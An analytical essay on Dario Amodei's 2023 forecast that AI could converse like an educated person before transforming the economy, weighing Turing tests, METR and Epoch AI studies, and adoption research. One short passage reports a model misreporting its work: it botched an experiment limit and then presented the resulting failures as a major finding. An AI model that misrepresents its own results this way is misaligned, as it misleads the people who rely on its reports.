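# Dario Amodei's claim that human-level AI will precede economic transformation

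## What Amodei said in August 2023

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In August 2023 he forecast that an AI system might soon converse as well as a generally educated person, but said that such a system might still have little effect on the economy. People often shorten this to the claim that human-level AI will arrive before AI transforms the economy. His view differs from the natural assumption that firms would replace people with machines that are equally capable, and that output and employment would change soon afterwards.

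Amodei made the forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 8 August 2023 as *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He had earlier worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and on which chatbots run). By about 2017 he believed that such models would keep improving as developers gave them more data and computing power.

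Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model, had come out the month before. Patel said that if someone had described its abilities to him in 2018, he would have said it had human-level intelligence, but it clearly did not. Amodei said that this had surprised him too. He recalled diagrams that place the village idiot and Einstein close together on a single scale, which would mean that a machine passes through the human range quickly. Instead he saw a wide human range, which models entered at different times for different tasks. They were perhaps already superhuman at writing a page without the letter E. But they were only beginning to prove fairly simple theorems, they made "really dumb mistakes", and they could not correct their own errors or complete a long task.

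When Patel asked what salary Claude would deserve as an Anthropic employee, Amodei compared it to an intern in most areas and a savant in a few, where it might be better than anyone at the company. He said even that comparison was awkward because a chatbot answers only one or a few questions and has no long experience to draw on. He did not give a single date for "human level," which would not have meant much with abilities this uneven.

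### The exchange

About 23 minutes in, Patel asked whether models might spend many years superhuman at some economically valuable tasks while remaining below humans at others. Amodei warned that such questions are much harder to answer than questions about scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and computing power to how well it predicts text. He guessed that models would improve in all areas. Mathematics and programming had been weak points, but the 2023 models had started to learn both.

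He then listed several levels of ability that a person might care about. They included the levels at which a model could cause a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, people could misuse it to make weapons of mass destruction, it could take over research from humans, and it could match the economic productivity of an average human. He said each had its own answer, but he suspected that "they will all come within a few years."

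A couple of minutes later, Patel asked when "something kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei said that it depended on the threshold. He thought that a model someone could talk to for an hour or so and find "basically like a generally well educated human" "could happen in two or three years." This conversational threshold is the only sense in which he forecast human-level AI in 2023.

He went on to name three thresholds that might come later: models that are existentially dangerous (a threat to humanity's survival), models that can take over most AI research, and models that "seriously change how the economy works". He suspected that models at the conversational threshold would not yet be existentially dangerous. He was less definite about research and the economy, saying only that the conversational threshold "may not be" the threshold for either. After the conversational threshold, he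 said, things became "a little murky", and the others might follow at various times.

Patel asked how a model could pass a Turing test for an educated person, conversing so well that a questioner takes it for one, and still not contribute to the economy or substitute for people in it. Amodei gave two reasons. First, a system that beats the average person at every task may still add little to work that depends on the best experts. Second, there is friction, because a company needs time to fit even a capable chatbot into its work and to get thousands of people using it well.

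Amodei illustrated friction with a customer-service chatbot, an ordinary commercial case, and skill with AI research, where a useful system would have to speed up the thousand people who are best at it. But most of the economy does not depend on the thousand best people in a field. Average people do a great deal of paid work adequately, and a system that really beat the average person at every task would seem quite useful there. So the first reason, skill, explains a delay in automating research better than it explains a delay in the economy at large. It extends to ordinary jobs only if those jobs also demand things that an hour of good conversation does not reveal. Amodei's remarks about long tasks and missing experience suggest this, but he did not make the argument.

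He also called the first reason "comparative advantage", which may mislead readers who know the term from economics. In economics, even a worker who is worse than others at everything has a comparative advantage in some task, because the advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do that task. A mediocre AI would have one too. Amodei seems to have meant only how much a system adds to what the people already doing the work can achieve.

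### How firmly he said it

Amodei said only that this could happen, and that the main thing that would stop it was a slowdown for the sake of safety, whether companies chose one or governments imposed it. Later in the interview, while discussing the risk that AI might help someone carry out a biological attack, he said he would not put his two-or-three-year statements at 100% and added, "It could be 50-50." He was talking about dangers, so it would be a stretch to read this as his exact probability for the conversational threshold, but it is the closest he came to giving a number.

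Two to three years from the interview is August 2025 to August 2026. The condition about a slowdown does not seem to have applied in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly, but he published that essay in September 2026, after the period had ended. One can therefore judge the forecast without allowing for a pause.

Amodei called the frictions "messy realities" and said that they did not change the basic picture, in which models help to build better models, speed up what people do, and end up doing most of the work. He distrusted precise mathematical predictions of this process and expected it to be "a mess", but he ended his answer to Patel by saying "it's going to happen fast." A moment later he predicted that spending on the largest models would grow by a factor of about 100, because people could see so much economic value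 in them. He did not say anywhere in the passage that economic change was distant or would be small, so his remark about the economy should not be read as scepticism.

Amodei's suspicion that everything would come "within a few years" suggests he had in mind a delay of years rather than decades. But the economic item on that earlier list was a model able to do what the average human does, whereas the later item was a serious change in how the economy works. By his own account of friction, an economy could take some time to get from one to the other. So he did not quite forecast that AI would transform the economy within a few years, although a listener could understandably have thought he did.

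### What people took him to have said

Marketing AI Institute's *Brace Yourself*, a short article about the interview, had "Human-Level AI in Just 2-3 Years" in its headline but left out what Amodei meant by "human level", which was human level in an hour's conversation. The article did include his caution that large economic effects might take longer. But a reader who doesn't know his definition will picture a machine that can do whatever a person can do, and the caution will then seem to contradict the prediction.

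Patel made the forecast firmer when he interviewed Amodei again in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled Amodei as having said that "we should expect" systems that are hard to tell apart from a well-educated human over an hour. This paraphrase changed "could" to "should expect" and turned a likeness into a test of whether anyone can spot the difference. The second change affects how people judge the forecast. Patel thought it had come true. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI, worked from the paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* and objected that telling the two apart is "very easy", though he allowed that the spirit of the forecast was about right. Amodei's original wording was "basically like", and a model can fit that description by conversing as well as an educated person, even if its speed or style shows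 that it isn't human.

A more serious mistake is to confuse the 2023 forecast with a later, much bolder one. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for what he calls powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He repeated the full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Powerful AI, as he defines it, is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, including the mouse, keyboard and internet, more skilfully than the most capable humans. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei specified that it is more than a "smart thing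 you talk to", a phrase that fairly describes what he had forecast in 2023.

The dates predicted for this higher bar are close to the 2023 dates, so the two sets are easy to confuse. In February 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement predicting the country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly no later than 2030. A year later Amodei told Patel that it clearly did not exist yet, and that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it was one to three years away. In June 2026 he wrote that another year or two of scaling would probably produce it.

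An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people interested in AI risk, shows how readers can treat the two forecasts as one. In the spring of 2025 a commenter wrote that Amodei had once predicted something very like artificial general intelligence in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still predicting it in two to three years. The commenter compared this to Elon Musk repeatedly announcing that fully self-driving cars were a year away. Cody Fenwick replied that this misrepresented Amodei's views, and compared the 2023 answer with the Paris statement to show that they described different things. The commenter was not persuaded, and responded that a well-educated human and a highly intelligent person sounded like much the same thing and that Amodei had never explained the difference.

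Fenwick was right about this. Amodei had explained the difference six months earlier, in his definition of powerful AI. The worry about sliding dates is slightly more justified for the country of geniuses alone. In October 2024, the earliest date Amodei gave for that was 2026, and by June 2026 it had become 2027. The new date is about a year later but still well within his outer limit of 2030, and the change doesn't affect whether the 2023 forecast succeeded.

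Even the word "precede" is firmer than anything Amodei said. He said that the conversational threshold "may not be" the point at which models seriously change the economy, so the two could still arrive together. But his two reasons support a stronger claim. If models' skill falls short where it matters, or if friction delays deployment, we should expect a gap. It is therefore reasonable to test the stronger claim, as long as it isn't presented as something Amodei promised.

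### The argument as premises

Amodei did not lay out a formal argument, and he did not say what would count as a serious change in the economy. A workable standard for economic transformation is a change in output, productivity or employment clearly larger than ordinary new technologies bring. With that supplied, his answers come to the following:

1. If nobody slows development for safety reasons, a model could reach the conversational threshold within two or three years of August 2023.
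2. A model can reach that threshold and still lack the skill that valuable work requires.
3. Where a model does have the skill, friction delays its useful deployment.
4. AI transforms an economy only when it has the skill for a large share of valuable work and firms have put it to use widely. (Amodei left this unstated, but the argument needs it.)
5. AI may therefore reach the conversational threshold before it transforms the economy. Either a lack of skill or friction would be enough to open the gap.
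6. The gap will be short, because models are improving quickly and increasingly help to improve one another. This is a separate claim, and it could fail even if the first five hold: the stronger the friction, the longer the wait.

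## Passing for an educated person and doing a job

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in August 2026. The experiments closest to the hour-long conversation he described are Turing tests by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, the longest of which lasted 15 minutes.

### Did models reach the threshold on time?

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported the first results, from two sets of five-minute games. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked which one was the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine half the time. The players, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, completed a little over 1,000 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. They picked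 ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, which suggests that most of them were not just guessing.

Those scores depended on the instructions the models received. The researchers told both models to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the instructions gave background information but no character to play, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and LLaMa-3.1's to 38%.

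Because five minutes is much shorter than an hour, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and 396 games. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Judges who exchanged more messages did no better. In the five-minute games, however, judges were better at spotting LLaMa-3.1 when a game ran longer, so results may change between 15 and 60 minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as future work.

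Two other experiments changed the task instead of the length. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one researcher's messages to build a system that imitated that researcher, then had it chat for up to ten minutes with the researcher's friends and colleagues. Judges preferred the system to a friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, but preferred the real person to the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Speech is harder for machines. According to *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best English-speaking system for a human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for human speakers.

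The Turing test doesn't quite measure what Amodei described. It is harder than his threshold in one way, because the judge is trying to spot a machine and has a real person to compare it with. But it is also easier, because judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a partner was human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". A model can win by playing an introvert who uses slang, which doesn't show that it can talk like an educated adult.

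That part of the forecast can only be judged by what people notice when they use the models. Patel, who had asked the original question, told Amodei in February 2026, "You were right." This was one informed user's impression, but by then it was hard to dispute that models had met the intellectual part of the threshold. They could discuss most subjects at least as well as an educated non-specialist, and the Turing tests suggest that they could sound human while doing so if someone told them how. The forecast most likely came true on time for text, but it is much less clear whether it did for speech.

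### What an hour of conversation leaves out

Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had expected that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. His view gives some support to the second premise of Amodei's argument, that a model can reach the conversational threshold and yet lack the skill that valuable work requires.

In the Turing tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won 21% of its games when it wasn't given a character to play, about the same as ELIZA. Any employer would get more use out of GPT-4o. Since two systems so far apart in usefulness can score about the same, passing for a person is clearly different from being able to do a person's work.

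Someone who can discuss accounting intelligently for an hour can usually also keep track of a set of accounts for a week, notice a mistake and ask for help when stuck. Job interviews rely on this. A model, however, might be able to hold the conversation without being able to do the work.

Amodei described this unevenness to Patel in 2023, and researchers now call such capabilities "spiky" or "jagged". He also pointed out that the text people put on the internet covers much of what they do but probably not all of it. A model can learn a good deal about the physical world from text without learning to move around in it.

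Uneven ability matters more in a job than in a conversation, because a person can steer a conversation towards what both sides do well, while a job includes whatever comes up. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time will get through all ten only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never catches them. A worker who is no more accurate at each step but catches most mistakes will do far better. In 2023, Amodei named error correction and long tasks among the weaknesses of models.

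He didn't expect these weaknesses to last. He thought that more training by trial and error would teach models to carry out long tasks without much extra computing power, and he expected the other weak areas to improve too. So on his account, unevenness explains a delay but isn't a permanent barrier.

### Comparative advantage and the last tenth of a job

Amodei's other point about skill, which he called comparative advantage, was about how much a system can add to the work of the best researchers. A small example shows how far this can differ from what economists mean by the term.

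Suppose that in an hour a researcher can either design one experiment or summarise four papers, while an AI can produce either a tenth of a usable design or two summaries. The AI is worse at both tasks. But the researcher gives up a quarter of a design to write each summary, while the AI gives up only a twentieth. The AI therefore has a comparative advantage in summaries, and the researcher should hand them over.

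Amodei was talking about how much more research will get done, and a weak AI can have a comparative advantage in a task and still add little research. If summaries took up 10% of the researcher's time, handing all of them to the AI would raise the number of experiments by at most 11%.

The same arithmetic applies to any job. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and a person must do the rest, output per person can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. If a report takes ten hours and AI does nine hours of the work instantly, the writer can finish ten reports in the time one used to take. A better AI can't raise that number unless it also takes over some of the writer's remaining hour. If the writer must spend another hour checking and repairing the AI's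 part, the gain drops from tenfold to fivefold.

Amodei has used this reasoning himself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that when machines do 90% of the work of farming, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so that part expands to fill the job. A few weeks later he mentioned Amdahl's law to Patel when explaining why AI speeds up AI research gradually. He also complained that people had misread his prediction that AI would write 90% of code as meaning that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He described the stages in between: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then does all of today's tasks. He said engineers might find higher-level work to do even after that.

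But even if people still do the last 10% of the job, the firm may need fewer of them. If customers want only twice as many reports and each writer can produce ten times as many, the firm needs a fifth of its writers. A tenfold rise in output per person across much of the economy would itself be a transformation, so the arithmetic can explain a lack of transformation only if AI does much less than 90% of the work.

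Amodei's own figures suggest that it was. By February 2026, he said, models were writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some other places, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%. By the formula above, AI would produce that speed-up if it instantly did about 13–17% of the work. Either writing code is a modest part of building software, or people spend much of the time they save checking what the model wrote.

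By the autumn this had apparently changed, at least in AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. This measures the pace of progress, not output per researcher, so it isn't directly comparable with Amodei's 15–20%. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible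 interpretations.

If the estimate is roughly right, though, the lack of skill that Amodei cited to explain a delay in AI research no longer explains much of it. In 2023 he treated the best experts as hard to help, but three years later they were among the people AI was helping most.

### Tasks and occupations

AI researchers drew a similar distinction between tasks and jobs at about the time of Amodei's forecast. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for the research project AI Impacts and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined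 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so friction in adoption cannot account for the 69-year gap. The gap is strange because one would expect a machine that can do every task to be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues did not know what explained it. Perhaps respondents thought that a job involves more than its tasks, such as responsibility for the result, or perhaps the word "occupation" made them picture something slower. The answers were also not very stable, since a year earlier the two dates had been 2060 and 2164. The survey is better evidence of how differently experts thought about tasks and jobs in 2023 than of when either milestone will be reached.

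### Learning on the job

Patel has a more specific idea of what a job involves beyond its tasks. Over many months, his video editors learn what his audience likes, what he likes and which trade-offs to make. He told Amodei that an editor's value six months into the job comes largely from this. He had also spent years trying to build tools with language models for jobs that take in text and produce text, which ought to suit them perfectly. When he asked a model to find the best clips in a transcript, it might do a seven-out-of-ten job. But he couldn't help it improve over time, as he could with an employee, so he still hired people.

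Amodei replied that models may not need to learn the way people do. Training gives them far broader knowledge than any person has, and they can also learn from whatever is in their context, the text they can consider at once. A million tokens (pieces of words) would take a person days or weeks to read. As an example, he said that programmers who use Claude seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the company's code and learn what might take a new employee six months.

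Patel thought coding was a special case because the code itself records much of what a programmer needs to know, and he doubted that many other jobs have such a record. He also mentioned a trial in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, felt more productive with AI but were in fact about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, and that a company under so much commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. That isn't a strong answer, since the developers in the trial also sincerely believed they were more productive. But the trial tested older models, and coding tools had improved a good deal by the time of the interview.

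The dispute depends largely on how much of what an employee learns is ever written down. Much of an editor's knowledge could be recorded. Amodei suggested that a model might study the history of past edits, watch earlier interviews, read viewers' comments and ask Patel's staff questions. To do this, it would need to use a computer reliably, and he considered the lack of that ability one of the obstacles to deployment. He recalled that models' scores on a standard test of computer use had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year. He also thought that longer contexts were an engineering problem and that models had a good chance of learning continuously on the job within a year or two. Patel noted that users already report worse results when contexts become very long.

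Amodei's concession matters more for his 2023 claim than whether he or Patel was right about memory. Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI editor as with a human one, after working with each for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, and said such an AI would come with the "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Thousands of people do the skilled work of editing podcasts, but Amodei associated it with a level of AI far above the conversational threshold. So in 2026 he still thought an AI could talk like an educated person and be unable to do an ordinary skilled job.

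### Real work in late 2026

Models have since become much better at long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured this for METR by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

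This removes much of one weakness that Amodei described in 2023, and makes the second premise harder to defend for software work with a clear specification. However, a time horizon is not the same as an ability to do a job. An employee who failed half of all three-day assignments would need close supervision, and many assignments have no answer that a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

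Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, came closer to testing whole pieces of a job by giving models its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described in October how six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low while running an experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. An hour of conversation with GPT-6 Astra would probably not reveal that weakness.

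Every one of those outputs would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, and someone has to find the faults before fixing them, so a score of 65% does not mean that Epoch saves 65% of the work. The next round, in November, covered six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

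These models are far beyond the conversational threshold. If they cannot yet do this work unaided, a model that had only just reached the threshold certainly could not, so the second premise looks secure for demanding research jobs. It looks less secure for ordinary jobs. Most well-educated people would also fail Epoch's standard, and they still earn a living. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre, and plenty of paid work requires no more than that.

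Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to grow as models meet the full standard on more tasks. By October, this had already happened with one task, basic chart-making. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so they dropped the task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

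## Why adoption takes time, and how much of the delay it explains

Epoch AI is a small organisation whose staff study AI, so it can hand a task to a model unusually easily once the model is good enough. Most employers are less familiar with AI, and many are far larger. Amodei's third premise is that friction delays their adoption of AI even when a model has the skill they need.

### From a working chatbot to a working department

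In 2023, Amodei told Patel about offering a customer a chatbot that could in principle do everything the customer's existing customer-service bot did. He said the customer would still have to work out where the chatbot fitted into the company and how people would interact with it. For instance, it would need access to orders, someone would have to decide which refunds it could approve, and staff would need a way to take over when it got stuck. A cleverer model alone would not settle these questions. Amodei distinguished between a chatbot that looks as if it is doing a task and one that 100,000 people are using. Many companies were already rushing to deploy AI, but were using it much less efficiently than they could.

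His main example in 2026 was Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs software. A developer working alone can install it and start at once. At a large company, lawyers have to review it, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to set up the accounts. Executives who don't follow AI closely must decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain the purchase to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. As a result, Amodei told Patel, enthusiasts and start-ups adopt a new product many months before a large food company does.

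After the purchase, a developer may still have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before its release. Amodei pointed out that the model can do the rewriting, but someone still has to tell it to.

Even so, large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology. Some found it so productive that they took shortcuts in their purchasing process, and they moved faster than they had when Anthropic offered only the usual way to connect Claude to their own software. The delay caused by friction therefore varies, because buyers work harder to remove obstacles when a product is more useful.

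### "Fast, but not infinitely fast"

By 2026, Amodei was describing two fast exponential curves, one for model capability and another, lagging behind it, for the models' diffusion into the economy. He expected AI to spread faster than any previous technology, but "not infinitely fast". He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after the country of geniuses, or possibly as many as five years after, though he doubted it would take that long.

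This delay affects how much computing power Anthropic buys, because the company has to reserve it a year or two ahead. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, the annual rate would rise from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion at the start of 2027 and $1 trillion by the end of that year. But Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. So he treats slow diffusion as a serious business risk, not just as an explanation for why AI has changed so little.

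Anthropic's revenue is one test of his description. He said it grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added another few billion in January 2026. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year, since no company can become larger than the whole economy, but he expected it to stay fast.

"Fast, but not infinitely fast" describes these figures well. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may not be producing much more as a result. Even $10 billion a year is only about 0.02% of the $50 trillion or more that Patel said people earn in wages. We also can't tell from revenue what is limiting growth, because easier purchasing and better models both bring in customers, and Anthropic kept releasing better models.

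### "Diffusion is cope"

Patel disagreed with Amodei, telling him that "diffusion is cope that people say". He meant that when a model can't do something, people comfort themselves by calling it a diffusion problem. He argued that an AI should be much easier to take on than a person, since it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and its copies can share what they know. Once a company has tested one copy of a model, it can also use as many more as it likes without the risk that comes with hiring each new person. Companies go through the trouble of hiring people all the time because people are useful, so if they are slow to take on AI, it is probably because AI can't yet do the job.

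Amodei replied that diffusion delays were real and did not come only from the models' limitations. As evidence, he said that large companies adopted Claude Code later than start-ups did, even though their developers could use it just as easily. He also rejected the idea that AI was already basically at human level and companies just had to catch up. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "everyone in Washington would know it".

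Claude Code is a good example because the product is the same for everyone, so its abilities can't explain why some companies adopt it later. But the lag is a matter of months, which can't explain why companies that have had the tools for a year still need people to do most of the work. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, so he and Amodei disagreed mainly about how much of the delay it explains.

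Patel's comparison with hiring is a little unfair to AI, because companies have contracts, managers and long experience to help them take on people, and they are still working out the equivalents for AI. But new employees also remove a lot of friction themselves, for example by asking for a missing password or finding out who approves refunds. Companies would need to prepare less for an AI that could do the same, so some of the friction they experience is due to the model's lack of skill.

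Three comparisons can help show whether the delay comes from slow adoption or from the models' limits. If similar companies have the same model and only some use it well, the difference must come from the companies. If use jumps everywhere when a better model appears, the older model was probably the obstacle. If people who already have the tools get no more done with them, slow purchasing can't explain the lack of gains.

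### Developers who already had the tools

METR's trial of experienced programmers, which Patel raised with Amodei, tested people in that last position. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen developers with moderate experience of AI completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

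METR (2026) found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). These developers did not have to wait for legal review or budget approval. The simplest explanation is that early-2025 models were little help to people who knew their code so well, which supports Patel. But the developers may also have needed more practice with the tools, which would be a form of friction.

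METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

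People don't usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that doesn't help them, but the developers in the first trial had overestimated how much AI was helping them. If the returning developers did become faster, they did so within about a year. Better tools and more practice could both have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

How people use the tools may matter a great deal. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times across the seven people. Since they all shared an employer and a tool, slow purchasing can't explain the range. But they may have done different kinds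 of work, and the language model's estimates are weak evidence.

Saving time is also different from producing more value, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR (2026) asked about value for this reason in its survey of 349 technical workers. It gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. The dashboard might count as many hours saved but be worth little.

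Anthropic's staff face about as little friction in adopting AI as anyone. METR (2026) estimated how much AI helps the company's researchers, starting from an eightfold rise in the code they produce. The estimate depends on how much of their work is coding. In the simplest version of the model, if coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code means only twice as much research, because the cube root of eight is two. So a company can adopt AI almost completely and still gain much less than its use of AI would suggest.

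### Factories, and the case for a longer wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. They argue that diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. Caution and regulation slow it further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

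One of their precedents is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for productivity growth in American manufacturing until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. But it often made no sense to abandon a usable old factory, so many owners waited.

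A company that puts a chatbot into an unchanged customer-service department is like the factory owner who replaced only the steam engine. But AI runs on computers and networks that companies already have, and it can do some of the work of reorganising. Electrification shows that a plainly useful technology can take 40 years to pay off, but AI won't necessarily take that long.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found much faster growth among businesses with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these businesses rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among companies that were already customers in June 2025, so new customers accounted for only about half of the growth.

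Use also accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If companies had simply been learning at their own pace, those that started earlier should have accelerated earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected customers broadly, but they do not identify it. Better models could explain the pattern, and if so, that would favour Patel's explanation.

Other results favour Amodei's explanation. Larger public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but they used it less per employee. Companies that had previously invested more in research and in their own organisation were also more likely to adopt it, as one would expect if adoption takes preparation. Chatterji and colleagues describe adoption as "only the beginning of deployment". All of them are OpenAI employees or paid contractors. They measured the use of one product but not what customers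 achieved with it, so a sevenfold rise in text could come with a much smaller rise in useful work.

### Capability multiplied by diffusion

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, combine capability and diffusion in a model of the American economy. It describes AI mainly with three numbers:

- *m* is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by its share of total pay.
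- *d* is how often people actually use AI for those tasks. If AI can review contracts but companies use it for one contract in ten, *d* is 0.10 for that task.
- *a* is the productivity gain each time they use it, measured as a logarithm. A value of 0.45 means a gain of about 57%.

The share of work done with AI is *m* × *d*. The effect on productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, is approximately

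Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where TFP is total factor productivity, the standard name for this measure, and 0.6 is the share of national income that goes to workers. GDP rises by more than this, because AI also attracts investment and so increases the amount of capital.

Korinek and colleagues set *m* at 0.14 and *d* at 0.10 for the middle of 2026, so AI does 1.4% of the work. If *m* rose to 0.5 but companies used AI no more often for the tasks it affects, AI would do only 5% of the work. If *d* also rose to 0.6, AI would do 30%. With *a* at 0.45, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 0.4% for 2026, 1.4% if only *m* rises, and 8% if both rise. A large improvement in AI can therefore leave most of the economy unchanged while diffusion lags, as Amodei's argument requires.

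The three scenarios for the start of 2030 differ in all three numbers, and also in how much AI replaces workers instead of assisting them:

| Scenario | *m* | *d* | Work done with AI | *a* | GDP compared with no AI | Annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.30 | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 0.45 | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.80 | +32.4% | 15.4% |

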